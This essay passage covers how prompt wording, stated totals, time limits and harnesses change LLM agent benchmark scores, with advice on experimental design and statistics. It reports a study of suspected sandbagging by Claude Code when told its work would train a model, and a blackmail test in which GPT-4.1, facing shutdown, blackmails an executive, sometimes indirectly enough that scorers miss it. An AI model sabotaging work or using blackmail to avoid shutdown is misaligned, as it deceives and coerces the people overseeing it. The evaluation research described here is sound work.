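That may have happened in a November 2026 test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users had accused Claude models of sabotaging AI research, which an Anthropic employee denied. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), published on Xinya Du's website, kept the task the same and changed only what the agent was told about how its code would be used. One version of the prompt didn't mention the code's use. The second said the code would become training data for a new model, and the third added that no human would review it.

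The main task came from KernelBench, where an agent writes kernels, small programs that speed up calculations on a graphics chip. A kernel passes if it compiles, gives correct results and runs faster than the standard software. In the first experiment, on eight designs, the pass rate fell from 92% with the plain prompt to 69% with the full description. Sessions with the full description also took longer and cost more. Of these, 39% reached a 20-minute limit, compared with 5% with the plain prompt, according to KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), a German report on the study.

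A little algebra shows how much of the fall the limit could explain. Let b be the share of sessions that the limit cuts off, q the pass rate of sessions that finish in time, and c the pass rate of those that don't. Then

pass rate = (1 − b) q + b c

Suppose the description changed only how long the agent worked, so that q and c were the same under both prompts. The two pass rates and the two values of b then give q = 95% and c = 28%. These values are plausible, since a cut-off session can still pass if it has saved a working kernel, and KIberblick reports that five of seven cut-off sessions with a saved kernel passed. The whole 23-point fall could therefore have come from sessions running out of time, with no decline in the quality of finished work. The calculation doesn't rule out such a decline, because other values of q and c would also fit if they differed between the prompts.

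The fall may have been small. In a larger run with 36 designs, the gap shrank to 7% of the plain prompt's result, with an interval from 25% worse to 11% better, and the second description did worse than the third. The first run was also flawed because comments in the script that checked the kernels mentioned the study's purpose. The script was the same for every prompt, but the agent may have combined that clue with the description.

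The increase in effort is better supported, because it also appeared in a second task, fixing a planted bug in a program that trains a small language model. Claude Code took 5.7 turns per session with the full description and 4.8 with the plain prompt, a rise of 19%. But the median session lasted about a minute and a half under either prompt, and all 81 sessions found the right fix. The reason for the extra turns is unknown. The agent may have been checking its work more carefully. The study also couldn't isolate the effect of mentioning the lack of human review, because every prompt that did so also mentioned AI development.

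The agent worked harder, so "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, would be an odd name for this. Someone who saw only the first pass rates could easily have called it that.

A stated total could do the same thing. Suppose the building test gives one point for each object in the agent's final report, and nothing if no report arrives within 40 actions. An agent that doesn't know the total finds four objects, reports them and earns four points. An agent that knows there are five keeps looking for the last one until it runs out of actions, so it never reports and earns nothing. Knowing the true total lowered the score by making the agent more thorough. A budget counter might have prevented this if the agent had acted on it.

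A time limit can also create a difference in scores between models that respond to a sentence in the same way. If one model usually takes 12 minutes on a task and another takes 17, and a new sentence makes both work a quarter longer, the first will take 15 minutes and the second just over 21. Only the second model's score would drop under a 20-minute limit, and neither score would drop under a one-hour limit.

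Real benchmarks show some of this sensitivity. When Phan and colleagues extended their TextQuests runs without booklets from 500 steps to 800, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.2 points and GPT-5 mini gained 5.2, which cut the gap between them from 7.3 points to 4.3. The researchers call the additional progress minimal, and for most purposes it is, but it raised GPT-5 mini's score by a third.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

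Readers can look for problems like these only if evaluators publish what they ran. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports with scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same coding benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, they knew the scores came from different harnesses but still couldn't tell which to cite.

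They then scored twelve well-known papers that introduced benchmarks, eight for agents and four older ones for ordinary question answering or programming. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed each of five things: the exact version of the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The harness score didn't apply to the four older benchmarks. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of its runs or fully specified its harness.

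The harness category slightly raises the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it pulls the average down. In their table, the agent papers averaged 0.44 on the harness, and leaving it out lowers the overall average to 0.36, so the gap comes from the other categories.

The harness scores are also a limited measure of whether papers disclosed their prompts. Full marks required a digest (a code that identifies the exact software image in which the agent ran), and no agent paper gave one. AgentBench printed its prompts in an appendix and stated its limits on turns, yet it scored 0.5, the same as papers that may have disclosed much less. The audit therefore doesn't show how many of the eight let a reader check the prompt. One person scored all twelve papers in a single pass, working from abstracts and code repositories for two of them, and the sample is too small to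 represent the field.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also propose a standard record to accompany every published result. Would it reveal that someone had added "there are 5 objects"? That depends on where the sentence went:

| Where the change appears | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A different hash, or the new text if the evaluator publishes it |
| Task message to the agent | Nothing directly; perhaps a new benchmark version |
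| Counter shown during the run | Nothing directly; perhaps a new harness version |
| Count in a tool's output | Nothing directly; the record lists tools by name |

A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Comparing hashes would prove that two evaluators used different system prompts, but it wouldn't show how the prompts differed. It also wouldn't reveal a mistake that stays unchanged in the prompt, such as the misstated budget that Karim and Keon found in their own laboratory prompts.

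The other three rows matter more here, because totals and counters usually appear in task messages and tool results. The version numbers would help only if the evaluator had saved the edit as a new version and made the code public. The record includes the maximum number of steps but doesn't show whether the agent was told it. Two runs could have identical records even if one agent was shown "25 actions left" and the other was shown no count. In the reservation test, a record that named only the search tool would have been the same with and without "total_matches: 2".

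## How to control for wording before comparing models

An evaluator who plans ahead can measure how giving the agent a count affects its scores. In the building test, the agent has 40 actions to find five objects hidden among twelve rooms, and the grader passes it only if it finds all five. The evaluator wants to know whether model A or model B searches better, but hasn't yet decided whether the prompt should state the total.

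### Setting up the test

As with the warehouse worker and the security reviewer, that decision should depend on the job the test simulates. Slinko and colleagues similarly matched their coding benchmark to real use by adjusting the number and position of extra questions. This made the conversations more like long real sessions and raised their similarity score from 59.6 to 77.8. If the job could involve either version, the evaluator needs to test both.

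Next, the evaluator should freeze every message the agent can see, including the prompt, tool descriptions, tool results and error messages, and give the whole set a version number. Karim and Keon's wrong budget was in a message that agents received only after a rejected order, so some complete transcripts are worth saving along with the templates. Copying settings by hand from one experiment to the next makes mistakes more likely. The follow-up test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) avoided this by loading its settings directly from the main experiment's code.

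After any edit, even a correction, all the models have to run again. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, so comparing one agent's new score with another's old one would have been badly misleading. When all 19 agents took the corrected version, their ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders. This suggests that repairing broken tasks has little effect on the overall ranking, but agents ranked close together can still swap places at that correlation. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which changed the time and memory limits, repaired tasks and removed those that had become too easy.

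Each model should then do each task under each prompt. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) did this with six agents and three prompts, starting every agent from the same 116 points partway through a task, with the same history and remaining budget. A hint to consider how the requirements depended on each other changed success by between −2.8% and +5.2%. Adding a worked example raised success from 41.7% to 58.3% for one Qwen-based agent but lowered it from 89.7% to 85.3% for an agent called Decider v1.2. Testing only the Qwen-based agent would have wrongly suggested that the example helps all agents.

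Evaluators should run the trials in random order, mixing models and prompts, so that a change over time isn't mistaken for an effect of the total. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) added new treatments to a negotiation experiment several months after the original runs. Baseline rates had shifted between batches, so it compared the new treatments only with control runs from the same batch.

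Such hidden changes can affect scores as much as a sentence in the prompt does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and varied only the computing resources. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with strictly enforced ones. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, but hasn't measured the effect. Doing the runs in random order protects against time-of-day effects, but not against running model A on a bigger machine than model B.

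Step limits also matter, because if a count makes agents search for longer, more of them will reach the limit. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, Gemini 3.5 Flash hit a 20-step limit in 89.2% of rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 0.5%. Extra time can help or hurt, depending on what the agent knows. On the galaxy task of Wiedmann and colleagues, a longer time limit worsened the average score when the prompt gave no help and improved it when the prompt explained how to load the specialist model.

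Testing at two limits also exposes agents that ignore the limit. *Choosing What to Observe* (2026) let models look at either one or two sources of evidence, and the best first choice depended on how many they could look at. None of five open models switched correctly in any of 40 pairs of tasks, so several that started correctly with two looks failed with one. GPT-5 mini, given an image and a map, switched correctly in all 48 of its pairs. Without a second condition, the evaluator can only guess whether information about the limit affected the agent's behavior. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) acknowledges this uncertainty about its mazes, where agents wandered. The prompt never gave the number of steps left, and the study didn't test a version that did.

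### Separating a fact from an order

Adding "Find all 5 objects" to a prompt gives the agent a number, an order and a longer prompt. Seven versions of the prompt would separate these:

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| No count | nothing |
| Irrelevant sentence | "The walls are gray." |
| Neutral total | "There are 5 objects." |
| Progress count | "You have found 3 of 5 objects," updated after each action |
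| Directive without a number | "Find all the objects." |
| Directive with a number | "Find all 5 objects." |
| False total | "There are 7 objects." |

All seven should state that the grader passes only a full set. Otherwise "Find all the objects" would reveal the grading rule as well as giving an order. The comparisons then work as follows:

| Difference in score | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence − no count | The effect of adding any sentence at all |
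| Neutral total − irrelevant sentence | The effect of knowing the number |
| Progress count − neutral total | The effect of repeating the number and keeping it up to date |
| Directive without a number − irrelevant sentence | The effect of the order |
| Directive with a number − directive without | The effect of the number when there is already an order |
| False total − neutral total | Whether the agent follows the number or what it finds |

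The second row measures the effect of the number without an order, and the fifth measures it with one. If the number adds 10 points in the second row and nothing in the fifth, the agent probably needed a reason to keep going, and either the number or the order was enough.

A progress count both repeats information and adds new information. To control for the repetition, *Real-Time Deadlines* included a condition that repeated the original time budget at every turn without saying how much was left. The building test could repeat "There are 5 objects" after every action. An agent may also fail to subtract its progress from the total. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) isolates this failure by using two groups of prompts. One gives the budget, the price of a tool call and the number of calls made, and the other gives the number of calls the agent can still afford. In the building test, the second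 kind of prompt would read "2 objects remain".

It is hard to find a sentence that is irrelevant to the task. For example, "The building has three floors" would help an agent search the building. *Witness* (2026), which tests whether agents can discover the rules of puzzle games, compares a card listing the true rules with a card of equal length that doesn't reveal them. The second card gives general advice, such as to keep rules short and testable, so it controls for getting advice rather than for getting more words.

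Prism, a set of AI agents built on Claude Code, automates experiments of this kind. It proposes small changes to an evaluation, runs each version and compares the transcripts. It studied one test in which a model acting as a company's email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. One version of the prompt dropped a sentence that praised independent work, and another replaced it with a dull sentence about who maintained the workspace. Small changes like these left GPT-4.1 about as likely to use blackmail but made its methods more indirect, and the test's own scorers missed much of the indirect blackmail. One of Prism's agents also noticed that a find-and-replace edit fails silently if the text doesn't match exactly. Both groups then get the same prompt, and the evaluator reports that the sentence has no effect. Comparing the final prompts before the first run prevents this.

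Giving an agent a false total does no harm in a simulated building, but it would be a bad idea on a live system. If five records are faulty and the agent is told there are seven, it might "repair" two good ones to reach seven.

### Calculating the interaction

Call one model under one prompt a cell. With two models and two prompts there are four cells, and the model-by-prompt interaction is

(A with count − A without) − (B with count − B without)

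The experiment with failing searches by Zhang and colleagues supplies four real scores. With Qwen2.5-7B as A, Llama-3.1-8B as B, and the running count as the added text, the interaction is

(0.360 − 0.192) − (0.266 − 0.263) = 0.168 − 0.003 = 0.165

So the running-count text raised Qwen's score by 16.5 points more than Llama's. (That text also repeated the agent's last judgment and asked it to choose, so the figure isn't the effect of a count alone.)

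The interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. Each score covers 300 questions, each run under six schedules. Even if all six runs of a question always succeeded or failed together, leaving only 300 independent results per cell, a rough interval for the interaction would run from 6.5 to 26.5 points. This calculation treats the four cells as independent and doesn't adjust for the other interactions that could have been picked from the same experiment.

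An interaction can also depend on the units. Suppose a count raises one model from 50% to 70% and another from 90% to 97%. The first gains more percentage points (20 against 7), but the second cuts its failures by a larger share (70% against 40%). A change in which model leads doesn't depend on the units, so Qwen's move from trailing without the running count to leading with it would appear in any of them.

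Models that score near 0% or 100% have little room to show an effect. When Zhao and colleagues compared a stated count with a full list of records, they therefore kept only the 18 agents that acted in at least 80% of runs with a single record. The others acted so rarely that a second record could hardly lower their rate. An evaluator can check for the same problem with a short pilot before running the full test.

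### How many runs it takes

A pass-or-fail run with a 50% chance of success has a variance of 0.25, so a score averaged over n independent runs has a variance of 0.25/n. The difference between two models combines two such scores, so it has a variance of 0.5/n. The interaction combines four, so it has a variance of 1/n.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). For an effect of 10 points, the number of runs per cell is therefore

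Difference between two models: n = 2.8² × 0.5 / 0.1² = 392

Interaction: n = 2.8² × 1 / 0.1² = 784

The interaction also needs four cells where the plain comparison needs two, so the whole test grows from 784 runs to 3,136. Halving the effect quadruples the numbers:

| True effect | Runs per cell, difference | Runs per cell, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 196 |
| 10 points | 392 | 784 |
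| 5 points | 1,568 | 3,136 |

Many published experiments are far smaller. One comparison in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) used 25 episodes per cell. Claude Opus 5 made the right decision in all 25 under both prompts, yet the interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to +13.3 points. A test of that size can detect a very large effect, such as the change from 0 out of 25 to 25 out of 25 in another comparison from the same experiment, but finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists.

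Running all seven prompts on two models would take 10,976 runs, at 784 for each combination of prompt and model. Most evaluators will have to choose two or three comparisons, and should do so in advance. If they test many and report only the largest difference, that difference is likely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues registered their hypotheses beforehand and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

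Pairing by task can cut the bill. If all four cells use the same buildings, a hard building lowers all four scores, and the subtraction removes most of its influence. Let ρ be the correlation between any two cells' results on the same building. With one run per building in each cell, the number of buildings needed is

n = 784 × (1 − ρ)

If half of the buildings are easy, with pass rates around 90% in every cell, and half are hard, with rates around 10%, then ρ is about 0.64 and 282 buildings are enough. If every building is equally hard, ρ is zero and pairing doesn't reduce the number of buildings needed, though it does no harm.

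The analysis has to keep results from the same task or building paired. For two models under one prompt, McNemar's test compares the number of tasks only A solved with the number only B solved, and excludes the rest. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) used it to show that the leading model changed with the number of tokens allowed. For an interaction between model and wording, the evaluator can calculate the four-cell difference for each building, resample the buildings a few thousand times, and measure how much the average varies. Zhang and colleagues used this method with 2,000 resamples for differences between conditions.

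Repeating runs on the same few buildings is a poor substitute for adding more buildings. An evaluator who runs each of 20 buildings 40 times learns a lot about those 20 but little about whether the results would hold for another 20.

The seed should fix where the objects are, so that every cell uses the same building, but it generally won't make a model's replies repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of software bugs. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

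### What to record besides success

The log of a run contains most of what an evaluator needs to see how a count changed the search.

| Record | In the building test |
|---|---|
| Places visited | The share of the twelve rooms that the agent searched |
| Repeats | Searches of rooms that it had already searched |
| Stopping step | The action on which it called "finish", and how many objects it held |
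| False completion | Whether it claimed to have every object when it didn't |
| Cost | Actions, tokens and money, including what it spent after the last find |

The places an agent visited can show whether it failed to find an item or failed to recognize it. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to work out which file or message a user was referring to. Among the stronger models, 70–92% of failures happened before the agent had found the right item. Once an agent had found it, it chose correctly 87–91% of the time. For agents like these, a sentence that widens the search could improve results far more than one that makes them choose carefully.

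Interpreting repeats takes some judgment, since going back to a room is sometimes sensible. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sorts an agent's experiments into strategic ones, repeats of the same observation, and random ones that change several things at once. Guidance about exploring raised the share of strategic experiments, but the models that experimented most strategically weren't necessarily the best at the task.

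Evaluators should report the step at which an agent stops together with its last message. On AutoLab, a set of long research tasks, *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that agents ended 65.6% of runs themselves, after a median of 32% of the time budget. They claimed to have completed the work in 86.7% of those runs and mentioned time in only 3.4%. An agent that stops because it thinks it has finished might respond to being told the total, while one that stops because of concerns about time is more likely to need a budget counter.

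An agent may also stop because it has worked out the wrong total. In one run described in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an agent opened a file of several million items, and the tool truncated its output and printed a warning. The agent overlooked the warning, concluded that the file held 49 items, wrote 49 answers and marked the task complete. It had used about 50,000 of its 5 million budgeted tokens. A success rate would record only a failure, whereas the transcript shows which sentence was missing from the prompt.

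An agent's resource use is easier to interpret when the evaluator knows when the agent had done enough. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) scores the intermediate versions of a coding agent's work, which shows when the solution first appeared and how many resources the agent used afterwards. Some later changes help and others break a working solution, so stopping earlier isn't always better. In the building, the evaluator could likewise count the actions between the fifth pick-up and the call to "finish". Telling the agent the total should bring that number close to zero.

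### Judging an agent's moves

Counting rooms doesn't show whether a particular move was a mistake. Park and colleagues devised a way to judge this on their grid maps, where agents have to find tasks and complete them in the right order. At each step, what the agent has seen so far determines what it ought to do:

| Situation | Reasonable action |
|---|---|
| No known task is ready to complete | Explore |
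| The final goal is ready | Go to it |
| Other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells are known | Go to one of them |
| Other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells are known | Either |

A move is an error if it takes the agent no closer to any reasonable destination. That rule alone would let an agent shuttle forever between two destinations, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore calculate a *stale score* for the stretch since the agent last reached a new cell or completed a task. It is the sum of three numbers:

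- the closed loops in the agent's path, which equal the connections used minus the cells visited plus 1;
- for each connection between cells, the number of crossings beyond two;
- for each cell, the number of visits beyond two.

When there are several reasonable destinations, a move that raises the stale score is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. If the agent steps from cell X to cell Y, back to X, and then to Y again, the first two steps aren't errors, because an agent may need to turn around. The third step is an error because it crosses the same connection a third time. An error counts as an exploration error if the agent had to explore at that point, as an exploitation error if it had to use what it knew, and as both if either was reasonable.

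Across 13 models, exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 95% of the variation in success, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. The task partly guarantees this, since an agent can't complete what it hasn't found.

In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 played with four prompts that differed only in their strategy line. One prompt had no such line, and the others favored exploration, favored exploitation or asked for a balance. The exploration line produced the fewest exploration errors and the most successes, while the exploitation line produced the fewest exploitation errors, so the metric detects the effect of one sentence. Because this test used only one model, it can't show whether wording affects models differently. Adding a running record of the map and the tasks, a larger change to the harness, raised GPT-4.1 from 63.0% to 92.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from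 51.9% to 88.9%, which cut the gap between them from 11 points to 4.

Park and colleagues warn against ranking models by these error rates. An agent's path determines how often it faces each situation, so two agents on the same map effectively take different tests. An evaluator studying counts would also have to adapt the table, because entering another room after five finds is an error only for an agent that knows the total. Using the same definition of error for both prompts would penalize agents that don't know the total for sensibly continuing to search.

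If telling an agent the total makes it search longer, that alone is no reason to expect it to succeed more often. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), seven models ran experiments on simulated gene networks to diagnose a fault. Models that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better, but this may be because stronger models both ran more experiments and diagnosed better. When sessions were compared within the same model, those with more experiments than usual for that model succeeded 26% of the time, and the others 29%.

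### Measuring what the agent could have done

Grams and colleagues instead ignore individual moves and assess how valuable the agent's discoveries are. As in their formula from earlier, R is the number of points the agent collected, and R<sub>σ</sub> is the most a perfect player could collect using only what the agent has seen. To get R<sub>σ</sub>, a program searches for the best route among the balls the agent has come across.

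The two numbers can rank models differently. In the rooms test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet collected 13.1 points on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro 9.9. But Gemini had discovered enough to earn 16.1, against 15.0 for Claude. (Both models are old, and the prompt had asked for information rather than points.)

This suggests a check for the building test. If stating the total raises R<sub>σ</sub>, the agent found more, but if it raises only R, the agent made better use of what it had found. Grams and colleagues tried other instructions on a larger grid. When told to explore, with no mention of the task, Mistral Large left about as much undiscovered as before but gave up more points along the way. Models also responded differently to the ordinary instruction, with Mistral Small behaving more as if told to collect points and Mistral Large more as if told to explore freely.

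The method requires a program that can find the best route, which limits it to environments that someone has designed and fully understands. Grams and colleagues tried using a language model instead and got unreliable results. *ExplorationBench* (2026) offers an alternative for tasks about discovering rules. Each system explores an invented world on its own, and in a separate condition every system receives the results of the same fixed set of experiments. If system A beats system B only when they explore on their own, A's advantage comes from choosing better experiments.

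Giving agents more information can change what they do far more than how much they discover. In *ULTRADISCOVERY*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a document outlining the hidden law of a simulated world and left others to work it out on matched copies of the same world. Agents with the document ordered three times as many interventions but made only about one more of the eighteen possible findings. Li and colleagues also varied whether the evidence was scattered or gathered together, and measured how this interacted with the document using the same difference of differences as above.

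### Which prompt is the right one

Suppose the evaluator has done all this and gets the same invented scores as in the first building test. The winner still depends on how the evaluator uses those four numbers:

| Method | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard prompt, no count | 60% | 66% | B by 6 |
| One standard prompt, with the total | 78% | 70% | A by 8 |
| The best prompt for each model | 78% | 70% | A by 8 |
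| The average of the two prompts | 69% | 68% | A by 1 |

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard under which every model runs in the same harness and the same reproducible environment, so that a difference in scores must come from the model. Harnesses currently differ a great deal. One tool-use benchmark surrounds its tasks with about 200 words of instructions, while a general-purpose harness called smolagents uses about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. The standard could change through numbered releases, and researchers would compare scores only within a release.

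Zhu and colleagues would use a standard harness only to test which model contributes more when everything else is fixed. Developers would remain free to build products however they liked. They also reject using a commercial agent such as Claude Code as the standard, because other companies' models would then be working in a system designed for a competitor's model. A neutral harness doesn't eliminate this problem, because some models will have seen more prompts like the harness's in training than others.

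Zhu and colleagues compare their standard to a wind tunnel, where engineers test every wing in the same flow of air. The comparison also shows a limitation of the standard. The wing that does best at one wind speed may not do best at another, so a single setting can't establish which is better in general. The standard also wouldn't settle whether to tell the agent the count, because Zhu and colleagues leave the task description to each benchmark. The benchmark's author would still make that choice, and it would determine whether model A or model B came out ahead.

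Choosing the best prompt for each model, called elicitation, shows what each model can do at its best. A company choosing an agent, or a safety team looking for dangerous abilities, cares more about this than about performance under a prompt nobody would use. Similarly, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and agent software because the software also affects performance.

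Trying more prompts raises a model's best score even when none of the prompts is better than the others. If ten prompts each have a true success rate of 60% and each is run 100 times, the best will score about 67 or 68% on average by luck. An evaluator who tries ten prompts on model A and two on model B therefore gives A an unfair advantage. Choosing the prompts on one set of tasks and scoring them on another removes the effect of luck. Trying the same number of prompts on each model helps even out any real gains from tuning, though an engineer who knows one model well will still get better results from it.

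*RevengeBench* (2026), in which agents work out a game-playing program's strategy by watching it, combines the first two approaches. It runs all the models in one simple harness. It also reports a result for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own Codex, but labels it an upper bound for that model and leaves it out of the comparison. Codex improved GPT-5.5's average score from 0.15 to 0.12 (lower is better).

Averaging over several prompts helps because the choice of any one wording is arbitrary, and a result from it may not hold for others. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls testing one wording and treating the result as true of the task in general the "fixed-effect fallacy". With 500 trials per condition, one of the older models it tested counted the items in lists of ten correctly 78% of the time under one wording and 89% under another. Averaging suits a product whose users will phrase the same request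 in many ways. Precision then depends on the number of wordings as well as the number of runs. If the gap between two models varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average gap over five wordings has a standard error of about 2 points, however many runs each wording gets.

Averaging makes much less sense when the prompts contain different facts. "There are 5 objects" and "the building contains five objects" state the same fact, so an average over them describes a user who knows the total. Averaging a prompt that states the total with one that doesn't is meaningful only if the product has both kinds of user, and the weights should then match their numbers. A's one-point lead in the last row of the table is an average of this kind, and it doesn't show the 14-point interaction.

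For counts, whether the prompt states the total should depend on the intended use, and evaluators should average only over different phrasings of the rest of the prompt. An evaluator who doesn't know the intended use has no good reason to prefer one column of the table and should publish both. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) does this for a set of simple exploration tasks, giving each model's result with its best prompt and then the results for every combination of model and prompt. Readers can look up the combination that matches their use.
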